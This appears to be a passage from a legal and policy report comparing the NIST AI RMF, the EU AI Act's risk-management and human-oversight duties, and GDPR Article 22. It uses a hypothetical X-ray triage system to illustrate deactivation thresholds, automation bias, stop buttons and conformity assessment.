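NIST publishes a companion website, the AI RMF Playbook, that explains each outcome and suggests actions and records for it. The entry for MANAGE 2.4, in the chapter on the fourth function, *Manage*, largely deals with software that is dangerous by design. It lists situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or deactivate a system, whether or not the system is working as intended. These include when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, when it lacks the capacity to mitigate them adequately, and when it detects an impending risk that it cannot fix in time.

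The hospital could turn the suggested actions into a procedure like this one.

| Suggestion in the Playbook | What the hospital could do | What it could record |
|---|---|---|
| Review the thresholds for bypassing or deactivating the system | Switch off the sorting if two urgent scans wait more than four hours in the same week | The threshold, the reason for it and who approved it |
| Plan for backup systems | Have radiologists go back to reading scans in the order doctors request them | The procedure and the date of the last rehearsal |
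| Preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review | Keep the scans, rankings and logs from the week of the failure | What it kept, where, and who has access |
| Analyse the root cause | Find out whether images from portable machines caused the delays | The findings |
| Set criteria for redeployment | Test the supplier's corrected version on the hospital's own past scans | The results and the decision to restart |

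This is much more useful to a hospital than the outcome alone. The threshold is especially helpful because staff who agree in advance when to switch off the software do not have to argue about it during a crisis. The hospital still chooses the number, which could be two delayed scans or fifty.

NIST's own suggestions for records are more general than those in the table. They are questions, such as what testing the organisation has done to find errors, whether it has procedures for retiring the system, and how it used evaluations to decide whether to expand, keep or withdraw it. None of the questions under MANAGE 2.4 covers how long stopping the system would take, which an emergency department would want to know first. The explanation says that incidents leading to deactivation "require documentation and review", which is unusually firm wording for the Playbook.

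The Playbook, like the framework, is optional. NIST says on the Playbook's opening page that organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them.

### What Appendix C says about people working with AI

A procedure for switching off the software works only if somebody notices a fault and is willing to act. NIST discusses this in Appendix C of the framework, which covers how people and AI systems interact, in arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully autonomous. A system may make decisions by itself, pass them to a human expert, or offer the expert an additional opinion. NIST adds that oversight may be unnecessary for some systems, such as models that improve video compression.

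The appendix then gives reasons for caution about adding a person to the process. People bring biases to the design and use of a system, and opaque systems can make the effects of those biases worse. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, depending on their skills and preferences. In some conditions, such as perceptual judgement tasks, the AI can amplify human biases, making joint decisions more biased than those of the person or the AI alone. NIST adds that organisations that account for these differences can build teams that perform better overall.

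Reading X-rays is a perceptual task, so the warning applies directly to the hospital. Suppose radiologists tend to take chest pain less seriously in young women, and the software learned from their past decisions. A radiologist who sees such a patient ranked low may take the ranking as independent confirmation of her first impression, when it partly reflects her colleagues' mistakes. Having her approve every ranking would then do little to correct the error.

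NIST says further study is needed on how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output", and that data on how often and why people overrule systems in use may be worth collecting. A hospital could easily collect such data by logging each time a radiologist moves a scan up the queue. If nobody moved one in six months, the software might be excellent, or the radiologists might have stopped checking. Having someone who had not seen the software's rankings reread a sample of scans would help show which.

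But none of the 72 outcomes specifically covers collecting data on how often people overrule a system. An organisation can therefore achieve GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 without collecting this data, even though doing so is the most practical suggestion in Appendix C.

### The case for a voluntary framework, and the case against

NIST designed its framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" because it wanted to avoid "one-size-fits-all requirements". It intended organisations of all sizes and in all sectors to be able to apply the framework to any use of AI, "in varying degrees and capacities". NIST also aimed to keep the framework neutral between legal systems, encourage innovation and leave room for unforeseen risks.

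Some of this is persuasive. The organisations NIST addresses meet both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for planning rules, since they differ greatly and their outputs are hard to measure. A voluntary text can probably also be more ambitious than a binding one. For example, MEASURE 3.3 includes ways for affected communities to report problems and appeal against a system's results. Companies would presumably have fought harder over this if NIST could fine them for ignoring it.

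The objection is that nobody can violate the framework. A company could adopt five of the 72 outcomes, leave out MANAGE 2.4, and truthfully say that it uses the NIST AI RMF. The American meat plants also wrote their own plans, but they broke the rule if they shipped contaminated food. NIST's framework has no such rule, so the improvements that followed the food safety rules are weak evidence that the framework works.

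NIST partly concedes the point, saying that effective risk management needs accountability, a suitable culture and incentives, and that using the framework "alone will not lead to these changes or provide the appropriate incentives". This is a large concession, because the hospital would pay for the alarm while its patients bear most of the harm if there isn't one. The framework can help an organisation that wants to reduce such harm but doesn't know how, but is much less useful when the organisation knows how and would rather not pay.

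The incentive can come from outside, for example from a customer's contract. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring sees potential for a related document, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, to become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging a company's diligence on cybersecurity. Some US states already name the AI RMF in their laws, and federal agencies have binding practices of their own. Once a framework has legal consequences, its flexibility creates a problem, because a court may have to decide how many optional outcomes an organisation must achieve to count as following it.

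There seems to be no sound study of whether organisations that use the framework cause less harm. In 2023 NIST deferred evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in AI systems, and encouraged users to evaluate it themselves. NIST's website collects examples of organisations using the framework, which can show that people find it usable but not that their systems became safer.

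The framework's effects would be difficult to study properly. Two organisations that both "use" it may have adopted none of the same outcomes, so researchers would have to record which outcomes each one had adopted and how fully it had carried them out. They would also need to account for careful organisations being more likely to choose the framework.

### Profiles and the revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector, technology or organisation. NIST suggests that an organisation describe its current practice in one profile and its target in another, then plan how to close the gap. For example, a hospital might record in its current profile that only the supplier can switch off the software, and set a target that the radiologist on duty can do so within a minute. NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles.

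NIST also writes profiles itself. According to its main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, it released one for generative AI in July 2024, which suggests actions for risks specific to that technology. On 7 April 2026 it proposed another for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain in *Concept Note* that operators will increasingly rely on AI in their information technology and industrial control systems, where it must be trustworthy. *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the American standards body ANSI, lists energy, water and transport among the sectors and invites interested parties to help shape the profile.

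A profile for one sector could reduce some of the vagueness in the general framework, for instance by specifying how quickly an operator should be able to disconnect an AI system from a water treatment plant. But NIST describes the planned contents as practices for operators "to consider", so each operator would still decide whether to follow them.

NIST is revising the framework. It had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought the work forward. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a private cross-reference between the framework and another set of controls, still used version 1.0 on 10 November.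 The framework has kept its name, although *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September executive order instructed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence".

The instruction to remove these references gives NIST no obvious reason to change the outcomes on risk responses, residual risk or deactivation, which do not mention any of the three subjects. GOVERN 3.2, on roles in overseeing AI, is more likely to be affected because NIST placed it under a heading about "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST could keep the outcome's wording and move it under another heading, but organisations cannot know whether it will do so until a draft appears. The Playbook will not change until NIST has finished revising the framework.

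## The EU AI Act's duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act is binding on organisations, whereas the ISO standards and the NIST framework are voluntary. Smuha contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most regulators have produced, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. Article 9 of the Act also limits how the provider of a high-risk AI system can respond to risks. The provider must reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and may not simply warn people about them or accept them.

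Annex III of the Act lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a safety law in Annex I that requires an outside body to assess the product. The X-ray sorting software would normally count as a medical device and so be high-risk. Article 9 binds the supplier because it is the software's provider, while the hospital has the lighter duties of a deployer.

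The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 9, do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Article 9.

### Four steps and their limit

Article 9 treats risk management as a continuous process that lasts as long as the system does. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, has four steps:

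1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates other risks that appear in the data it collects once the system is on the market.
4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures to address the risks identified in step 1.

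Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, including the risks of foreseeable misuse. Step 4 is narrower. Read literally, it would let a provider evaluate a foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital running children's scans through software built for adults, and then do nothing about it. The broader reading makes more sense, because there would be little point in evaluating misuse if providers could then ignore it.

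Article 9(3) limits the whole process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Suppose the hospital has only one radiologist at night, who can't read the scans in time even when they are ranked correctly. The provider cannot hire a second radiologist, so it need not solve that problem.

This exclusion is fair when somebody else controls the cause of the risk, but the wording also seems to exclude a danger that nobody knows how to reduce. Such a danger might be the best reason not to sell the system, yet the provider would not have to count it in the residual risk that it must find acceptable. The gap is probably small in practice, because providers can reduce most risks a little by giving information, such as a warning to hospitals not to use the software on infants, and the authorities have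 separate powers against dangerous systems.

### Design before warnings

Article 9(5) lists what the provider must ensure when it chooses its measures.

| Measure | What Article 9(5) requires | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | Retrain the model on images from portable machines, or make the software refuse to rank them |
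| Mitigation and control | Where appropriate, adequate measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate | Build in an alarm for any scan that has waited four hours |
| Information and training | The information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training for deployers | Tell hospitals how often the software misranks images from portable machines |

This order is close to the ranking in ISO/IEC's safety guide, but the Act requires the provider to follow it. The measures are cumulative, so a good design doesn't excuse the provider from informing the hospital. When deciding what to build, the provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect hospital staff to have.

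ISO 31000 would let the supplier choose freely how to handle the risk. If retraining the model cost €2 million and a warning in the manual cost almost nothing, the supplier could print the warning, insure itself against claims and retain the risk "by informed decision". Article 9(5) rules this out if retraining is technically feasible. The supplier also cannot rely on the radiologist to catch the errors instead. Article 14 requires human oversight separately, and a supplier that provides it must still make feasible design changes.

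It is unclear how far cost limits the duty to reduce risk. The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, so on a strict reading the provider must pay for retraining even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Other wording suggests a softer duty: Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures. The Commission's 2021 proposal, which *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) analyses, required reduction "as far as possible". The legislature changed this to "technically feasible" without adding a reference to cost.

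No court has ruled on whether the AI Act lets a provider reject a feasible fix purely because of its price. A judge is unlikely to demand unlimited spending for a trivial improvement, but a provider that rejects a feasible fix on price alone takes a legal risk under the Act that it would not take under ISO 31000.

A design change can also reduce one risk while increasing another. If the supplier makes the software more likely to mark a scan as urgent, it will miss fewer collapsed lungs, but it will also move more healthy patients to the front of the queue, where they delay the people who need a radiologist at once. Article 9(4) requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact, but it has no formula for a trade-off like this one.

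### Who judges the remaining risk

The measures must keep the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, at a level that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement or what test they should apply. The provider runs the risk management system, so in practice it makes the judgement and writes its own risk acceptability criteria, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose the software misranks one in 100 urgent scans, and a feasible redesign would cut that to one in 200. The provider must adopt the redesign, but the Act sets no figure for deciding whether one in 200 is acceptable.

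Recital 65, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9* page, says that providers should justify and document significant decisions and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. However, a recital explains a law without creating duties of its own, so patients have no right to a say in the supplier's criteria. A draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, may give providers more guidance.

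The provider's judgement is still less final than a manager's approval under ISO/IEC 42001, because a public authority can examine it, disagree and order the provider to act.

### Testing against thresholds set in advance

The provider must test the system before marketing it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. The provider might decide that the software must rank at least 99 of every 100 urgent scans as urgent, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. If the software missed 1% of urgent scans, the probability of it getting all *n* of them right would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. The provider would therefore need to test 299 urgent scans without a miss, or a larger sample if the software missed any.

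A threshold set in advance prevents the supplier from scoring 96% and then setting the target at 96%. But the test is still a required result, in Coglianese and Lazer's sense, whose level the supplier chooses.

Software can score well overall and still perform poorly for a small group. If only 20 of the 299 scans came from children, a perfect score on those 20 could not rule out, at the same level of confidence, that the software misses almost 14% of urgent scans in children. Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups.

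That duty is only to consider, and it requires no particular safeguard. But once the supplier finds that its software performs badly on children, it has identified a risk, which it must reduce by design where feasible, like any other. An obvious way to comply would be to set a separate threshold for children and test it on enough of their scans.

Laboratory tests also can't show how radiologists will use the rankings on a busy night. Article 9 allows providers to test in real-world conditions, subject to safeguards in Article 60. Those provisions originally covered only Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council extended them in 2026 to products such as medical devices.

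### The technical documentation

The provider has to prove all this on paper. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the whole Act with the latest changes marked. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before it markets the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which for the X-ray software would include:

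- its intended purpose, and the main design choices with the reasons for them
- where the training data came from and how the supplier selected it
- dated and signed test reports
- its known limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of patients
- an assessment of the human oversight it needs
- a detailed description of the risk management system.

Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for areas such as design, testing, risk management and incident reporting. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market or into service.

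The technical documentation must demonstrate that the system complies with the Act, whereas ISO's Statement of Applicability records an organisation's choices. A supplier that carefully recorded its decision to skip a feasible design change would meet the ISO requirement, but under the AI Act the same record could be evidence against the supplier.

Outsiders, such as patients or rejected job applicants, have no general right to read the documentation. The public can usually see only a short entry in an EU database.

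### Checks before the system reaches the market

The provider assesses most Annex III systems itself. In other cases it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Most Annex III systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
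| AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray software | Whoever the product law specifies, which for medical software of this kind is normally a notified body |

The company that screens job applications for employers assesses its own tool, and no outsider has to review the tool or its documents before the first employer uses it. The company's staff check its quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that they designed the tool as the documents describe. The company then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules.

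Providers of biometric systems have this option only if there are standards they can apply. In October 2026, the European Parliament counted one published standard, which covers quality management. If the others are still unpublished in December 2027, and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

A provider can sometimes conclude that a system in one of the Annex III fields is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm. This exemption might cover a tool that only sorts applications by date, but not one that profiles the applicants. The provider must document its assessment and register the system. The 2026 amendment shortened the register entry but kept both duties. If the assessment is wrong and nobody notices, the provider avoids Article 9 entirely.

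### Market surveillance and fines

Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. They can demand the technical documentation and training data, and the source code if other ways of checking compliance have failed. They can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, who believes a company has broken the Act may complain to them.

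Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the operator to remove that risk. The authority can therefore reject the supplier's judgment that misranking one urgent scan in 200 is acceptable, even if the supplier followed every step of Article 9. Neither ISO nor NIST has a comparable provision.

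National equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain a provider's documentation. Since the amendment, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider if necessary. They can still approach the provider directly if another law gives them that power.

A provider that breaches Article 9 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million. Giving the authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger companies. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces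 a fine of at most €3 million for breaching Article 9, down from €15 million before the amendment.

These are maximum amounts, and nobody can yet say how large a typical fine will be. Member states write the detailed penalty rules and may also use warnings and other measures.

### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The original start dates were August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed these dates because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Commission had first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

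Article 9 will apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the regulation's recitals, one unit on the market is enough to exempt later units of the same model. If a supplier lawfully sells a single copy of its X-ray software to one hospital before 2 August 2028, it may keep selling the same version to other hospitals without meeting the new requirements. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, which limits the exemption, but the exemption also gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

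The amendment could also mean that Article 9 covers fewer products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify when providers of AI in regulated products may disregard parts of Articles 9 to 15 and some other provisions because the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Machinery is already outside the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Their wording will determine whether makers of factory robots keep the same duty to reduce risk through design first.

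The changes also let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Notified bodies for products such as medical devices may temporarily assess AI systems under their existing status, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission's AI Office now supervises many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that the company defies an order.

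The European Commission does not appear to have published guidelines on Article 9 as of early December 2026. In May it released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), which deal only with whether a system is high-risk, and promised further guidelines on the requirements themselves. By 1 August 2027 it must explain how providers can combine Article 9 with the risk management that product laws already require, as Article 9(10) allows. A maker of medical devices would then have a year to merge its procedures. Such guidelines are not binding, but companies have good reason to read them because member states must take them into account in their penalty rules.

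The Commission has made more progress on a related duty for deployers. Public bodies and some private companies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it for an Annex III purpose. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a draft template for this assessment is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

### Too demanding, or too trusting

Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment mostly provided more time. She blames the Act's design. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may be close to useless in another. Companies must combine the Act's conformity assessment with those required by other laws, and few notified bodies are qualified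 to do both. Complex rules also favour the companies that can afford the most lawyers.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli responds to part of this by pointing out that the Act can apply without the standards, because they are voluntary. The law does need a working authority in each member state, and Caroli considers the delays with these authorities the more substantial problem. The amendment also partly addresses Raposo's concerns through simplified paperwork and shared assessments.

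Caroli is right about the law, but that may not reassure a small supplier. Without a standard, it has to work out what "acceptable" and "technically feasible" mean, and it has no presumption of conformity to rely on if it guesses wrong. Still, Raposo's examples mainly show that the rules are uncertain and hard to coordinate, not that requiring a feasible design fix before a warning is excessive. Manufacturers of physical products have long had to meet the same requirement.

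Other critics think the Act relies too much on companies' word. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' self-declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The letter is about general-purpose models, but the complaint fits most Annex III systems at least as well. The screening company decides which risks are foreseeable, which fixes are feasible, what score is good enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and then certifies its own decisions.

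In recital 125, the legislature defends limiting outside assessment, at least in an initial phase, on the ground that professional certifiers have more experience with product safety than with the other uses of AI. The shortage of notified bodies that Raposo describes supports this. If every hiring tool needed an outside assessment, many might wait years for one or be assessed by somebody who knew little about hiring. A company that certifies itself also knows that an authority may later inspect its files and fine it.

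This second defence depends on the authorities. They would have to look for bad systems on their own initiative, because misranked applicants seldom find out and so rarely complain. If Caroli is right that many authorities are not ready, self-assessment will start with little supervision. The Commission can respond without a new law, because Article 43 lets it extend assessment by notified bodies to the rest of Annex III.

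## The EU AI Act's duty to provide for human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. This duty applies even if the provider judges the remaining risk acceptable. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to carry out the oversight. Neither article generally requires anyone to check each output. Both articles start to apply in December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk rules.

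### Oversight as a design requirement

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore meant to catch errors that remain after the supplier of the X-ray software has fixed what it can by design.

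Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that rejects job applicants by itself needs stronger oversight than one that suggests an order for reading their CVs. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this idea to earlier EU policy papers. They argue that proportionality leaves little room for weak measures, because the systems concerned are already high-risk. In 2019, the EU's expert group had suggested that intensive testing could make up for weaker oversight. Article 14 has no such provision, so even a thoroughly tested system must allow for effective oversight.

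Providers can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The X-ray supplier might build in an off switch and instruct hospitals to have a radiologist review the waiting list every hour. Unlike Article 9, Article 14 does not rank these options. However, a supplier that leaves all the oversight measures to the hospital must still deliver software that a person can understand, overrule and stop.

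### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". It mostly describes these people's abilities rather than the system's features, so the provider has to work out which features the system needs.

The people overseeing the system must understand its capacities and limitations and be able to monitor its operation for anomalies. The X-ray software would need to come with accuracy figures for different patients and machines, and with a display that makes faults visible. If the software normally marks one scan in ten as urgent, but one night marks only one in 200, the radiologist should be able to see the drop.

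Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. They fear that providers will just print a warning, and argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, somebody has to find out whether the warning works. They describe measures used to reduce racial and gender bias in US courts, including on-screen reminders, a slower pace, simpler tasks and records that can reveal a pattern over many decisions. The X-ray software could also occasionally hide its ranking of a scan until the radiologist has given her own.

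The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that a scan has an 80% probability of showing an urgent condition, or that it looks more urgent than 80% of other scans. The software must make clear which meaning applies, and might also highlight the part of the image that raised the score. Article 14 mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example and does not require any particular kind of explanation.

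Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. If a radiologist moves a scan up the queue, the software must not move it back down. A hiring tool has to keep the applications it rejects, because a recruiter can't reverse a rejection if the tool has deleted the applicant's file.

Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state. For the X-ray software, a safe state might be a list of all waiting scans in the order doctors requested them. A button that left radiologists with a blank screen would not be enough. NIST's outcome on deactivation is similar but optional for organisations, whereas the AI Act's requirement is mandatory for providers. Neither text sets a time limit for stopping the system.

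### The two-person check for biometric identification

The strictest rule in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to pick out a person's face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that somebody is who they claim to be, such as a phone recognising its owner.

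Suppose a stadium lawfully uses face recognition to find banned fans, and the system flags a man at the gate. Two trained people must separately compare the images before a guard turns him away. If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one false match in 100. If the second reviewer copies the first, the rate stays at one in ten. In practice, the rate will probably fall between the two, since a blurred image is hard for both reviewers to judge.

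The check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A mistaken identification can do the most damage in these fields. Griesel and Matschak recall that the Commission said in its 2021 plan for AI that systems in law enforcement, migration and asylum should never make decisions on their own. The exception does not contradict that principle, since one person may still have to decide, but it lets a legislature remove the requirement for a second person's judgment.

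Article 26 adds some safeguards when police use an AI system to search recorded footage for a suspect. Police must get authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed by a court. They don't need authorisation for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

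### What deployers must do

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not define these terms. Arguably, a recruiter lacks authority if they need a manager's permission to reinstate a rejected applicant, and lacks support if they have to review 200 applications an hour.

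The 2026 amendment did not change the duty to provide for human oversight, but it weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Under the new Article 4, as the European Parliament and Council adopted it, providers and deployers must support the development of their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the necessary training, so an employer cannot put an untrained recruiter in charge of a high-risk hiring tool. The Commission's new power to relax the Act's requirements for regulated products covers Article 14 but not Article 26.

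Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in decisions about them. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

The duty to suspend use is where the Act differs most clearly from the voluntary standards. Suppose the hospital follows the instructions and finds that the software repeatedly puts seriously ill children at the bottom of the queue. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk in the Act's sense, roughly a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, it must stop using the software and, without undue delay, inform the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance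 authority. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a manager could have accepted the same risk and kept using the software. The hospital must first judge the danger itself, however, so if it monitors carelessly, the duty to stop may never be triggered.

### Whether anyone must check each output

An off switch can protect people only if someone considers using it, and the rules differ in how far they require a person to consider it.

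| Rule | What it requires | Must a person consider each case? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4) | A system that people can oversee effectively | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two separate confirmations of a remote biometric identification | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 26(1) to (5) | Suitable overseers, monitoring, and use according to the instructions | Only if the provider's instructions require it |
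| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, unless an exception applies |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise argues that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the Act for putting only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify.

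That criticism is a little too strong. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the system's instructions for use, and it refers to their freedom to organise their own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". If the X-ray supplier's instructions require a radiologist to review the list every hour, a hospital that never has this done is breaking the law. But the amount of oversight then depends heavily on what the supplier writes. A supplier that wants to sell to understaffed hospitals has a reason to require little oversight, although its measures must still be proportionate to the risk.

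Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A company whose tool ranks job applicants therefore can't avoid Article 14 by promising that a recruiter will make the final choice.

Laux and Ruschemeier identify a gap in an exemption for some Annex III systems. The exemption can cover a system that detects patterns in earlier decisions, if the provider does not intend it to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Automation bias may still lead the reviewer to follow the system's output. If the provider decides that the exemption applies, neither the duty to address automation bias nor the rest of Article 14 applies.

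### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and, unlike Article 14, protects people directly. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the GDPR's recitals include the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

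The right has exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A person may therefore have to ask before anyone looks at their case.

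The wording raises a question about decisions in which a human takes part but nearly always follows the machine. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed a version of this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it used or their weights. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, decided whom to contract with.

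The German court that referred the case saw that this could leave her without protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give her the extra information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the lender could not give it because it did not have it. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" and warned that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

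The same reasoning could apply to the company that screens job applications. If employers reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score may count as the decision, even though a recruiter formally rejects the applicant. The company would then need to rely on one of the exceptions. The CJEU did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. An employer that followed the score in 60% of cases would be much harder to classify than one that followed it in 99%.

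Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an employer can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still breach Article 22. It might use well-designed software, train its recruiters about automation bias and give them authority to overrule the score, yet still base its decisions on the score in practice. In 2021, however, the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier have the better argument where the score comes from another company, as in the SCHUFA case. The ruling less clearly applies to an employer that runs its own tool, because that employer can obtain the information an applicant needs, which narrows the gap in legal protection that worried the Court.

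The Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a separate reform of data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. It also reports, in *The Digital Omnibus*, that a draft of the member states' first compromise text left out the change.

### The Spanish agency's advice

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published one of the more detailed guides to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The guide is not binding, and the agency intends to update it as European standards develop. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive.

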